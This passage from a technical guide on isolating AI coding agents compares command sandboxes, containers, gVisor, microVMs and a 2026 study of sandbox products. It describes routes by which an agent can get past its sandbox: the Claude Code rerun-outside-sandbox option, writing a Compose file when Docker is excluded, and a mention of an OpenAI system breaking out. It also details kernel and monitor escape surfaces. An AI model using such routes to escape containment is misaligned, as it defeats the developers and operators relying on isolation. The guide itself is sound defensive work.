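| OpenCode, Hermes, Pi, Mistral Vibe | None built in | None | Does not apply | Barbaste and colleagues |

These defaults change quickly. Zhong and colleagues list Landlock as Codex's mechanism, but by July 2026 Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI had reduced it to a fallback for older setups. The entries for Cursor, Copilot and Gemini CLI could also go out of date, so it is worth checking a tool's current documentation before relying on them.

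Codex and Claude Code have the fullest documentation of the tools, and Codex has the stricter defaults. Its commands have no network access and can write only to the project and temporary folders. It also keeps the project's `.git` folder read-only, which protects the saved history that a developer would use to undo a mistake. When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to shell start-up files, editor settings and the parts of `.git` that can run code. An ordinary Docker mount protects none of these, so a command sandbox can be safer in this respect than a container with the project folder mounted.

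The weak point of Claude Code's sandbox is that the model can request to rerun a blocked command outside it. In the ordinary modes, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed" unless a rule, such as one for `curl`, already allows the command. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the rerun needs no approval. A user who turns off prompts because the sandbox is on therefore lets the model run commands outside it. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these reruns.

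Missing software can also leave commands unprotected. If Bubblewrap isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. Codex uses its own helper instead and displays a warning, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict the user namespaces that Bubblewrap needs. OpenAI suggests a command that lifts this restriction for every program, while Anthropic suggests a rule that lifts it only for Bubblewrap. Anthropic's solution is better because the restriction still protects the host from other programs.

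A command sandbox also covers less of the agent than a container can. In Claude Code, it applies only to shell commands. The file-editing tools, hooks (commands that the harness runs at set moments) and local servers that supply extra tools run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work. For that, it recommends a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which puts the whole Claude Code process behind Bubblewrap or Seatbelt.

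Docker commands don't work inside the sandbox, so users sometimes exclude them from it. Anthropic warns that the agent can then write a Compose file in the project and run it with the user's full access. This creates the same problem as mounting the Docker socket in a container, even when no socket is mounted.

Pi, a minimal coding agent, deliberately has no built-in sandbox because, according to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The rerun option shows that this concern is reasonable. But Pi's tools run with all the user's permissions unless the user adds isolation, and for most people a sandbox with known gaps is better than that.

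### When a container is enough

Docker calls its containers "quite secure" by default, especially when the processes inside do not run as root. For agents that run generated code, Podala Narasimha's paper argues for gVisor or a virtual machine instead, because a single kernel flaw is enough to let code escape a container. The paper reports no measurements of attacks, so the disagreement is mostly about which attackers to expect.

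A hardened, up-to-date container is usually enough for a developer working on a familiar project on a personal computer. The most likely harms are the agent's own mistakes and packages that steal whatever they can read, and neither depends on a kernel flaw. The mounted folder needs a backup whichever type of isolation the developer uses.

A container is harder to justify when the code comes from strangers, and harder still when the host holds other people's data. A service that runs code for many customers on one kernel exposes all of them to the next kernel vulnerability like Copy Fail, which attackers were using within days. Capable agents add to the risk because they can break out without an outside attacker, as an OpenAI system did. In these situations, and wherever nobody can promise to install kernel updates promptly, the code should not share a kernel with anything valuable.

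## Running the code behind a separate kernel or in a virtual machine

Copy Fail threatened every container on a machine because they all used the same kernel. Three designs avoid this by putting another kernel between the generated code and the host kernel. In gVisor, an ordinary program does the kernel's work. In a microVM, a virtual machine with few simulated devices, the code runs on its own real Linux kernel. A full virtual machine works the same way but simulates many more devices.

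The differences are easiest to see in a single request, such as a script opening `/work/results.csv`. In a container, the script makes the system call `openat`, and the host's kernel finds the file, checks the permissions and opens it. To escape, an attacker needs one usable flaw in the parts of that kernel that the container's filter exposes.

### gVisor: a kernel that runs as a program

gVisor's substitute kernel, the Sentry, is a program that reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and networking. By default, it relies on seccomp, the kernel feature that Docker uses to refuse certain calls. gVisor uses it differently. As gVisor's *Platform Guide* explains, the host's kernel interrupts the script at each system call and hands control to the Sentry, which works out the answer.

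The Sentry can handle some requests without the host, such as looking up the script's process number in a table it keeps for the sandbox. But `/work/results.csv` is on the host's disk. In gVisor's original design, a helper program outside the sandbox, called the gofer, opened such files for the Sentry. This was safe but slow. Google Cloud describes an early version that sent the gofer a separate request for each part of a path, so opening a file three levels deep took at least three requests, while a later version needed only one.

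Most file requests now skip the gofer. Ranjan (2023), in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*, explains that the gofer gives the Sentry open handles to the container's folders at startup. The Sentry then opens files in those folders through the host's kernel, but cannot follow symbolic links or use `..` to leave them. In Ranjan's tests, looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast, and more realistic workloads took 12% less time.

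The change weakened the Sentry's own system-call filter, which used to block all attempts to open host files but now has to allow some. Ranjan acknowledges that gVisor therefore depends less on the filter and more on Linux's separation of file systems. Users who prefer the older arrangement can set `--directfs=false`, according to gVisor's current documentation.

To escape, an attacker has to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel through the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry and the host's kernel share no code, so one flaw is unlikely to work against both. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits. None of this protects data that the sandbox is allowed to use, as gVisor's security introduction points out.

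After installing gVisor as a Docker runtime, a developer can add `--runtime=runsc` to the hardened command in the previous section. The developer can check that this worked by running `dmesg` to print the kernel's log, which under gVisor includes joke messages such as "Searching for needles in stacks". The quick test command `runsc do` is unsuitable for untrusted code because by default it lets the code read the host's entire file system.

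### MicroVMs: a guest kernel and a small monitor

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the virtual-machine monitor that Amazon Web Services built to run many customers' code on the same servers. Cloud Hypervisor is another monitor, and libkrun is a library that lets other programs act as one. Kata Containers uses a separate monitor to start each container in its own virtual machine, so people can keep their existing container images.

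In a Firecracker microVM, the script's `openat` call goes to the guest kernel and does not leave the virtual machine. The guest kernel finds the file in its own file system and checks the permissions. If it already has the data in memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise, it requests a numbered block from its simulated disk. The processor switches from the guest to the host, and Firecracker reads that block from a disk image, a host file containing the guest's whole disk. The host kernel handles a read from this one large file and never receives the name `results.csv`.

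Agache and colleagues chose simulated disks over shared folders for security. The host's file-system code is large and complex, and a guest that can request only disk blocks cannot reach most of it. Many local tools instead share a project folder with the guest so that developers can see changes immediately. Software on the host then has to handle requests for individual files, which exposes more of the host's code to attack.

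Firecracker is designed as if the guest kernel were already hostile, so an attacker gains little by taking it over. To escape the virtual machine, the attacker still needs a flaw in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. A companion program, the jailer, confines Firecracker before the guest starts. In 2020, it left Firecracker with access to a few files, 24 system calls and a short list of device commands. An attacker who took over Firecracker would need another flaw to get past these limits, but a flaw in KVM could bypass them because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

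Monitors can have serious flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a vulnerability record from April, describes one that let a root user inside the guest crash Firecracker and possibly run code on the host. Running code also required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, and the record lists no known exploitation. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix the flaw, which was in Firecracker's support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. PCI support was deliberately left out of the 2020 design. In June 2026, Firecracker 1.16.0 added a preview feature for attaching PCI devices to a running microVM. The monitor is still small, but descriptions from 2020 no longer cover everything an attacker could target.

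A product can also use Firecracker without using all these barriers. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source system that runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM, but the system's first version does not use the jailer.

### Full virtual machines

A full virtual machine handles the script's request in the same way, with a guest kernel and a monitor. QEMU, the usual monitor for full virtual machines on Linux, can simulate more than 40 devices, including USB, video and sound. Agache and colleagues counted over 1.4 million lines of code in QEMU, compared with about 50,000 in Firecracker, and noted that QEMU could need up to 270 different system calls. Both QEMU and Firecracker also depend on KVM, which added 120,000 lines.

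An attacker again needs a flaw in the monitor or in KVM, but QEMU has more device code in which to look for one. Much of that code is for devices that a particular machine may not have, so not every QEMU machine is easy to escape. Removing unneeded devices is a sensible precaution.

The extra devices are useful when an agent needs to test a Windows program or use a graphical desktop. Firecracker could not start Windows without major changes. Northflank's *Firecracker vs Cloud Hypervisor* lists Windows 10 and Windows Server 2019 among the systems Cloud Hypervisor supports, so the choice isn't always between Firecracker and QEMU.

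### Three meanings of "bare metal"

People use "bare metal" for three different arrangements, only two of which involve a virtual machine.

A bare-metal hypervisor runs virtual machines directly on the hardware. Scholz, in *Firecracker vs QEMU*, gives VMware ESXi as an example and contrasts it with VirtualBox, which runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Scholz puts KVM in the same category as ESXi because it turns the Linux kernel into a hypervisor. But a KVM host still has a complete Linux kernel, so the category is a poor indicator of how much code an attacker could target.

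Cloud companies also rent out bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines on which customers can run virtual machines. Amazon did this internally when it moved Lambda, its service for running short programs, to Firecracker on such servers.

Finally, the code can run directly on a physical machine set aside for it. In a survey by Prasakis, 2 of the 26 people who were isolating their coding agents used a separate computer, such as a Mac Mini.

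| Arrangement | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine on a hypervisor installed directly on hardware | The hypervisor and other virtual machines, unless the code escapes | Data inside the virtual machine; possible leaks to other virtual machines on the same processor |
| Virtual machine on a rented physical server | The same, and no other customer uses the processor | Data inside the virtual machine; possible leaks between the renter's own virtual machines |
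| Dedicated physical machine with no virtualisation | The developer's usual computer, as long as the network and shared accounts offer no way in | Everything on the dedicated machine, including its operating system |

A dedicated machine is simple to understand, but if the developer signs in to their usual email, code repository and cloud accounts on it, the agent's code may be able to use them all. After a takeover, the developer also has to reinstall the operating system, whereas a virtual machine is easy to delete.

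### Leaks through a shared processor

A virtual machine has its own kernel, but its instructions still run on the host's processor. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. A wrong prediction can leave traces in the processor's cache, and a program may be able to work out another program's secrets from them by timing memory accesses. Spectre is the best-known attack of this kind. gVisor does not prevent such attacks either, because it intercepts only system calls, and ordinary instructions still run directly on the processor.

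For servers that run code from many customers, Agache and colleagues recommend turning off hyperthreading, which lets two streams of instructions share one processor core. They also recommend enabling current processor protections in the host's kernel and not sharing memory pages or files between virtual machines. Amazon applied these measures to Lambda but acknowledged that they reduce performance and that less demanding users might skip some.

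Files from a common image can cause a similar leak. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), a study of containers and virtual machines, explains that gVisor sandboxes started from the same image may share its stored files instead of each getting a private copy, which creates timing differences that an attacker can measure.

These leaks matter most to services that run different customers' code on the same machine. Renting a whole server keeps other customers' code off it, but leaks can still occur between the renter's own workloads. For one developer running one agent, a readable password file is a much easier target, so hiding it should come first.

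### Start-up, memory and file access

Firecracker's 2020 design paper reports that each microVM takes about 125 milliseconds to start and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory. Vendors still quote these figures, but both are narrowly defined. Agache and colleagues measured startup only until the guest kernel started its first process, using a stripped-down kernel and no network connection. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer in the same test, so a developer who uses a standard kernel can expect to wait about a second.

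The memory figure covers only the monitor's overhead, not the memory the guest uses. In the paper's measurements, this overhead was about 3 MB for Firecracker, 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. A microVM with 2 GB of memory can therefore use slightly more than 2 GB on the host.

More recent start-up figures are much higher. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed how long fresh containers took to start from standard images. Docker took 0.57 seconds, gVisor 0.68, Kata Containers 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4. The paper presents a competing product, Edera, which is a reason for some caution. Still, these figures are probably closer to what a user experiences, because starting a container involves more than booting a kernel. In the same tests, memory copying was noticeably slower in Firecracker and gVisor than in the other systems.

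Packages and data also take time to load. *Readie* (2026), a paper on faster sandboxes for agents, identifies this loading as a major cause of delay and keeps both ready in the memory of a saved sandbox. At the slow end, Ghosh reports 28.5 seconds for a test that downloaded an image, started a microVM and ran the system's checks. If the download took most of that time, a faster monitor would make little difference.

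Operators can hide the delay by starting microVMs in advance. The number needed is roughly the requests per second multiplied by the start-up time in seconds. At five requests per second, operators need about 12 ready if each takes 2.4 seconds to start, but only one if each takes 125 milliseconds. Lambda keeps a small pool of ready microVMs because even 125 milliseconds was too slow when a user was waiting.

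gVisor claims an advantage in memory because its sandboxes can take and release memory as needed, while a virtual machine reserves a fixed amount. The difference is smaller in practice than this suggests. Agache and colleagues ran Firecracker with up to ten times as much memory and processor capacity promised to guests as the server had, relying on the guests not to use it all at once.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports that sequential file reads were about 20% to 40% slower under gVisor for agents at a healthcare technology company. Opening a network connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds. Neither delay mattered much for these agents, because each call to the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Slower file reads could noticeably delay an agent that spends most of its time compiling code.

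File benchmarks can be especially misleading. Jim Junior (2026) reported in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* that gVisor was five to six times faster than an ordinary container in a disk test, when one would expect it to be slower. He suspected at first that gVisor's handling of temporary changes had affected the result. Firecracker's large writes also looked fast in its 2020 results, partly because it did not make sure the data had reached the disk. It managed only about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000. Its developers expected to fix both limitations. Timing the project's own build and tests is more useful than any of these figures.

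Startup time matters more when the agent needs new sandboxes often. A two-second start is trivial in an hour-long session, but if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command, startup can take longer than the command itself. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a lighter sandbox for agents, makes this objection to using containers and microVMs to run a 50-millisecond Python script.

### Programs that slow down or stop working

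gVisor slows a program mainly when the program makes system calls. Each call requires a switch from the program to the Sentry, and some require another request to the host. In *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant*, gVisor (2021) published figures from the financial technology company Ant, where intercepting a call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. At that rate, ten million calls made one after another would add about seven seconds. gVisor has since replaced its default method of interception, so current figures will differ.

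Pure computation avoids this overhead because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. gVisor's *Performance Guide* therefore predicts little slowdown for training a machine-learning model. It reports large slowdowns for small database requests and for serving small files, where programs do little between system calls. Installing thousands of small package files or searching a large repository similarly involves little work between system calls. A microVM handles these calls in its guest kernel, so its overhead comes mainly from disk and network access.

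Some programs don't work in gVisor at all because they need Linux features that the Sentry lacks. *AI Code Sandboxes* found that gVisor rejected `io_uring`, which speeds up file and network access, and `userfaultfd`, which lets a program manage its own memory faults. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker because of such gaps. Agache and colleagues, by contrast, found no software that failed in Firecracker except programs that needed particular hardware. Rejecting these two features does improve security, since `io_uring` has flaws that led Docker to block it too, and `userfaultfd` can help an attacker exploit flaws elsewhere in the kernel.

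Graphics processors are the most common hardware of this kind. A virtual machine can use one through passthrough, which gives the guest direct access to the device but requires suitable drivers in the guest. Northflank lists passthrough for Cloud Hypervisor but not for Firecracker. Unikraft's *Release 12*, an August 2026 update to a platform for virtual machines, added Nvidia graphics processors, but each one stays reserved for its virtual machine even while the machine is stopped. gVisor contains code that follows the interface of Nvidia's Linux driver, so users should check that their driver version works with gVisor before choosing it.

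MicroVMs can also be hard to run on rented machines. Most cloud machines are already virtual machines, so running a microVM inside one requires nested virtualisation. The provider has to give the customer access to the processor's virtualisation features, and switches between the inner machine and the hardware take longer. Lewis and Pratt (2020) argue in *Platform Portability* that running virtual machines safely and quickly therefore requires expensive physical servers or special cloud machines.

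gVisor's default mode does not need these processor features, which makes it convenient on an ordinary cloud machine. gVisor's blog goes further and says that microVMs "must run on bare-metal hosts", which is an overstatement. Its own *Platform Guide* says that gVisor's KVM mode can run with nested virtualisation, although usually more slowly than the default mode. Anyone planning to use microVMs in the cloud should check what the provider allows and measure the speed.

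### Containers on a Mac

On a Mac, Docker Desktop, Colima and Podman run containers inside a Linux virtual machine because macOS has no Linux kernel. If an attacker escapes a container in a way that would give them control of a Linux computer, they control only the virtual machine and need another flaw to reach macOS.

All the containers in that virtual machine still share one kernel. If another container there holds a test database and its passwords, an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw from the agent's container could get the data and the passwords. The attacker could also reach any Mac folders the virtual machine can access, which may include more than the folder mounted in the agent's container.

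The extra virtual machine makes kernel flaws less of a concern on a Mac, but it doesn't make a careless mount safe. It protects only code that runs in a container. Commands that an agent runs directly in the Mac's terminal use the Mac's own kernel and the developer's account.

### Local microVM tools

Several recent tools give an agent its own microVM on the developer's computer. Docker released one, Docker Sandboxes, in January 2026. Prasakis, who wrote SideKernel, compared it with Docker Sandboxes and three smaller tools on a Mac. Prasakis chose 23 tests, which measured convenience rather than resistance to attack and covered features that developers had found missing or awkward in other sandboxes. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, while Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12.

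| Tool | Project folder | Network limits | Storage for secrets outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Mounted automatically | List of allowed sites, which the user can change during a session | Agent logins and other secrets |
| SideKernel | Mounted automatically | One switch that blocks everything except Claude's service | Claude's login only |
| Microsandbox, SmolVM, Shuru | Mounted by a command before the sandbox starts | List of allowed sites | None built in |

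SideKernel uses Apple's virtualisation software and a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers. A program on the Mac adds Claude's login to requests after they leave the microVM, so the agent's code cannot normally read the login. SideKernel supports only Claude Code and has had no formal security review. Docker Sandboxes supports most major coding agents and records which sites the sandbox contacted. It is free but closed-source, so outsiders cannot inspect it as easily. Docker Sandboxes is probably the better choice for most people who want a local microVM today.

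In all five tools, programs inside the sandbox received no notification when the developer changed a file on the Mac, so a development server that normally reloads after every edit may keep showing the old version. The guest runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test native Mac applications. A sandbox based on Seatbelt is better for that.

Such inconveniences may discourage people from using sandboxes, but in Prasakis's survey of 68 users of coding agents, 35 had never used one, and 21 of those had never considered it. A third of the respondents worked in security, so use among developers in general is probably lower. Among the 33 who had used a sandbox, the most common complaints were network problems and having to set up their tools again, each mentioned by 8 people.

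All these tools can give the agent direct write access to the project folder, and two do so automatically. A stronger kernel boundary would not have saved the measurements in the earlier example. Ghosh's Tracekit Box, which needs a machine with KVM, instead gives the agent a copy of the project and returns its changes as a patch, a list of edits to apply to the original. It leaves out common types of credential file and anything the project's version control ignores. If the agent deleted `old_runs` from its copy, the original would remain until someone applied the patch. Applying the patch is an extra step for the developer, and the agent does not see edits made to the original while it works.

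## Comparing isolation engines by measurement

As a design, a microVM separates code from the host more thoroughly than a container does, but actual products also differ in their default settings, their known flaws and how quickly fixes reach them. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, June 2026) compares five products on all of these. Arrakis, E2B and Microsandbox run code in microVMs, using Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and libkrun respectively. gVisor uses its own user-space kernel, and Daytona at the time used containers started by runc.

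Andronchik and Lokhmakov distinguish the engine, which enforces the isolation (Firecracker, for example), from the product, which is the software built around it and determines the engine's version and settings. Several of the worst results came from those version and settings choices. They ran tests inside sandboxes on one physical server and examined source code and public vulnerability records, but did not try to break out of a sandbox.

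### System calls that reach the host

Each system call that reaches the host's kernel runs kernel code that may contain a flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced the host while each sandbox ran and counted the distinct system calls. In a container, the program makes these calls itself. In a microVM, the monitor makes them to provide disks and network cards, and in gVisor, the substitute kernel makes them.

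The table gives the counts under the study's heavier workload, along with two other measures that the following paragraphs explain.

| Product | Different host calls used | Calls the engine's filter allows | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details revealed, of 28 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 worker threads | 12 | 1 |
| E2B | 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| Microsandbox | 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
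| gVisor | 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| Daytona | 62 | No filter | 11 | 10 |

The number of system calls used shows how much of the host's kernel a sandbox touches in normal work. An attacker who takes over the monitor can also make calls that it never normally makes, limited only by a filter. E2B used 13 calls, but Firecracker's filter would have allowed 55. Microsandbox used 25, and because libkrun has no filter of its own, an attacker who controls its monitor could try any call the host's kernel offers. Microsandbox therefore looks safer than gVisor when judged by the calls used, but less safe when judged by the calls allowed.

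Neither count measures the number of flaws in the code an attacker can reach. Firecracker has the tightest filter of the five, yet two serious flaws became public in 2026, one in the monitor and one in its companion program, the jailer. A system-call filter limits what an attacker can do after exploiting the monitor, but it does not remove flaws from the monitor.

### Why a microVM product came last on kernel features

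For the next measure, Andronchik and Lokhmakov picked 14 Linux kernel features with a history of security flaws: a mix of system calls, devices and settings files. A small program inside each sandbox tried to use each feature, and they counted the feature as reachable if the attempt worked.

A reachable feature may not be exploitable, because the old flaw may have a fix and an attacker would then need to find a new flaw in the same code. The risk also depends on whose kernel provides the feature. In Daytona, all 11 reachable features belonged to the host's kernel, so a flaw in any of them could have exposed the host directly. In a microVM, the same test mostly reaches the guest kernel, so an attacker would still have to get past the monitor. In Arrakis and Microsandbox, the code already runs as root inside the guest, so many of these flaws would give it little additional access.

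This explains most of Arrakis's poor score. Its guest has a full-featured Linux kernel that blocks very little, which is convenient for an agent that installs and tests software. The 12 features in Arrakis are therefore much less dangerous to the host than the 11 in Daytona.

One of the 12 does affect the host. Arrakis gives its guests access to `/dev/kvm`, the device Linux programs use to start virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov sent it three harmless queries and received real answers, including that an inner machine could have up to six virtual processors. They didn't create an inner machine, and they couldn't tell whether Arrakis's developers intended to give guests this access. Running one virtual machine inside another requires extra work from the host's KVM code, so this setting gives hostile code more of the host to attack. Anyone who doesn't need virtual machines inside the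 sandbox has good reason to turn the setting off.

### Daytona's containers and ordinary Docker containers

Daytona's results are a poor guide to containers in general because its software started every container in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's system-call filter and AppArmor. Docker applies its default filter unless someone overrides it, and recommends leaving it in place.

Docker's default filter blocks at least six of the 14 features, including mounting file systems, loading small programs into the kernel and using the `io_uring` calls. All six were reachable in Daytona. An ordinary Docker container would therefore probably have left about five features reachable, the same number as gVisor, although the study did not test one.

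That estimate also shows the limits of relying on the count alone, because the ordinary container would still share the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter in Docker 29.5.2 allows 361 system calls unconditionally, compared with 84 for gVisor's filter and 55 for Firecracker's. Docker's filter blocks some of the most dangerous features but leaves much of the kernel exposed.

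Privileged mode also turns off the protection that Docker added against Copy Fail, the kernel flaw of April 2026. A privileged container therefore stays vulnerable until the operator updates the host's kernel, even if Docker is fully updated.

The choice also limited which protections operators could add. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether an operator could add each of seven Linux protections, including the system-call filter, AppArmor and a limit on the number of processes, without editing the product's source code. In Daytona, operators could not add five of the seven, four of them because of privileged mode. In gVisor they could add all but AppArmor, and in the three microVM products they could add all seven. They worked this out mainly by reading code, so a microVM might still stop working under one of the added protections. For example, running the monitor in a user namespace could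 cut off its access to KVM.

### What the code can learn about the host

Code in a sandbox can often read facts about the host machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks in each product, comparing the values the code could read with the host's real values. E2B and Microsandbox exposed none of the host's values. Arrakis exposed the processor's model, which its operator can hide with a setting. gVisor exposed the host's total memory and a hardware product name, because its developers had not yet replaced those two files with invented ones.

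Daytona's containers revealed ten details about the host, including the kernel version and disk serial numbers. The kernel version helps an attacker choose an exploit that will work, and a serial number lets code recognise the machine if it runs there again. These details are much less sensitive than a password, and a developer running an agent on a laptop can mostly ignore them. They matter more on a server where hostile code may run repeatedly.

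### Published flaws, and what having none means

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the security flaws published for each engine in the two years to 20 May 2026. They listed these counts alongside each engine's public fuzzing (automatically feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail).

| Engine | Published flaws | Classed as possible escapes | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
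| runc | 4 | 4 | Two narrow tests |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with public results |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 tests, compiled but not run |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |

libkrun's zero looks like the best result, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave libkrun out of their ranking. A program can have no published flaws because it has none, because nobody has looked, or because its developers fixed some without announcing them. libkrun is about 72,000 lines long, so the first explanation is unlikely. The authors found no public fuzzing and no academic study of it. Their conclusion is that its safety is unmeasured, and that a user of Microsandbox should be less certain about it in either direction.

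The published flaws support this reading, because most were found by people looking for them. An outside auditor found the possible escape in Cloud Hypervisor, university researchers found a weakness in gVisor's random numbers, and Anthropic reported one of the Firecracker flaws to Amazon. The Cloud Hypervisor flaw was in the code for simulated disks. The project already had a fuzzing test for that code, but its automatic checks only confirmed that the test compiled. Running the test might have found the flaw earlier.

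The counts can thus reflect how much scrutiny each engine has received. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class both Firecracker flaws as escapes, which seems wrong for one of them. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, exploiting the jailer flaw requires a user on the host who can already write to the jailer's folders. Code confined to the guest has no such access. AWS's bulletin on the flaw, *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), recommends that operators who cannot update restrict those folders to trusted users.

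The other, the PCI flaw, does threaten the host from inside a guest. But according to Amazon's April 2026 bulletin, PCI support is off unless the operator starts Firecracker with a particular option. Under the default settings, neither flaw exposes the host to attack from inside a guest, so Firecracker's record is better than the table suggests.

About 3,500 flaws in the Linux kernel became public in the same two years, nearly five a day and more than in any of the engines. Most require hardware or features that a given machine doesn't use, but a container exposes the host to any of the rest that its code can reach.

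### Fixes that exist and fixes that arrive

A fix reaches an operator after the engine's developers release it and the product adopts the new version. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured these two steps separately and found nearly all the delay in adoption.

Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released every fix on the day they announced the flaw. runc did so for 15 of its 16 recorded flaws and took 26 days for the other. These figures don't measure how fast the developers worked, because in a coordinated disclosure, such as that of the runc flaws of November 2025, the finder reports the flaw privately and nobody announces it until the fix is ready. The delay is then zero however long the work took.

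gVisor's developers work in the opposite order. They released the fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before announcing the flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov regard this as an advantage for operators, and it is one for those who install every release. An operator who updates only after a security notice would have run vulnerable versions for months longer than necessary, without any sign that a particular release mattered.

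The products varied far more in how quickly they adopted new engine versions. gVisor's own packages include new releases immediately. Microsandbox adopted new versions of libkrun every one to three months, and Daytona's standard installation used the up-to-date runc that comes with Docker. Arrakis had stayed on the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, while the engine's developers released 12 newer ones.

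The version's age, 471 days, is longer than the time Arrakis spent exposed to known flaws. The authors considered only two of the flaws fixed in the newer versions serious enough to single out. When they measured Arrakis in May 2026, it had lacked the fix for one flaw for at least 90 days and the fix for the other, a possible escape, for at least 7 days.

The similar delay of 399 days that the paper reports for self-hosted E2B can hardly be right. The paper dates E2B's choice of Firecracker 1.14.1 to April 2025, but Amazon's bulletin of 23 January 2026 names 1.14.1 as the release that fixed the jailer flaw, and the paper itself found that Firecracker's fixes come out on the day of the announcement. E2B's version was therefore probably about four months old at most, and should already have contained the jailer fix. It did lack the PCI fix for 44 days, which was a danger only if PCI support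 was on.

People who run E2B's software themselves get new Firecracker versions last, according to *fc-versions*, the company's guide to how it builds Firecracker. E2B first gives a new version to some users of its hosted service, then to all of them, and only then changes the default in the public code. The age of the public version therefore doesn't show which version the hosted service runs.

How someone installs a product can matter as much as the product. Andronchik and Lokhmakov first assumed that Daytona used Ubuntu 24.04's runc package. Ubuntu had decided not to fix the November 2025 flaws in that package because the changes were too intrusive, and its published fixes covered only another package format. But Daytona instructed users to install Docker from Docker's own site, whose version includes a fixed runc. Whether an operator running Daytona was protected from those flaws could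 therefore depend on where they got runc.

### A strong engine out of date, or a weaker one that is current

Suppose an operator is choosing between a microVM product with an old engine and a container product with the latest fixes. The engine's age is a warning, but the choice depends on whether a published flaw lets code escape from that version with the settings in use.

An old microVM with such a flaw is unsafe for hostile code. In May 2026, for example, Arrakis lacked a fix for a flaw in simulated disks in Cloud Hypervisor's default configuration. According to the public notice, an attacker could turn the flaw into a full escape. If there is no such flaw, as in a Firecracker machine without PCI support, even a year-old version of the microVM is probably still the better barrier.

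The current container has a weakness that updates can't completely remove. Even operators who installed every update could be exposed to Copy Fail for a time, because the exploit came out before many of the fixes. E2B, a vendor describing its own product, reported that the flaw did not affect its sandboxes. Its claim follows from the design, because code in a microVM can reach only the guest kernel's in-memory copies of files.

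One of the two weaknesses is also easier for an operator to fix. Arrakis set its engine's version in one line of an installation script. Changing that line after 12 releases could break something, so the operator would have to test the result, but the work is limited. No similarly small change gives a container its own kernel. For someone who runs strangers' code and can maintain the system, the best choice is therefore usually the microVM product with a newer engine.

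If nobody will do that maintenance, gVisor is the safest of the five, provided that the programs work in it. It combined a separate kernel with prompt fixes, and ordinary package updates keep it current. A microVM that nobody updates will eventually have a published escape. Neglecting a container is no safer, because the host's kernel needs updates too, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov's "current" rating for Daytona covers only runc.

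For a developer whose main worry is a mistaken `rm`, the choice hardly matters, because an accident doesn't exploit a flaw in Cloud Hypervisor.

### The authors' verdicts and where they apply

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ask four questions about each product and answer each question with a pass, a pass with reservations or a fail. They chose not to rank the products overall.

| Product | Resists escape | Hides host details | Accepts added protections | Receives fixes |
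|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Pass | Reservations | Reservations | Pass |
| Microsandbox | Reservations | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| E2B, on own servers | Reservations | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| E2B, hosted | Reservations | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Arrakis | Reservations | Reservations | Pass | Fail |
| Daytona | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The paper specifically warns against adding up the passes, which would put Microsandbox first. Microsandbox's one reservation, that nobody knows how many flaws libkrun has, concerns the most important question. Its pass for receiving fixes is also hard to interpret because libkrun has had no published flaws to fix.

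The grade boundaries seem fitted to these five products. A product that reveals one or two host details gets a reservation and one that reveals ten or more fails, but no grade covers three to nine. Missing information also counts differently from case to case. Hosted E2B fails on fixes only because outsiders can't see which version it runs.

E2B's grades are the most doubtful. A product passes on escape if it has no published escape flaw in the period and has either continuous fuzzing or a tight filter. Firecracker, which E2B runs on, has the tight filter. E2B therefore gets a clean pass, as gVisor does, if the jailer flaw is not an escape from the guest and PCI support is off.

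The verdicts also assume one trusted operator who runs hostile code on their own server. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave out attacks by one customer on another and leaks through a shared processor. A company that runs many customers' code would have to examine both before relying on these results. The server ran Linux with AppArmor, so the study doesn't cover SELinux. All products were tested with their default settings, so a hardened one may isolate code considerably better than the table suggests.

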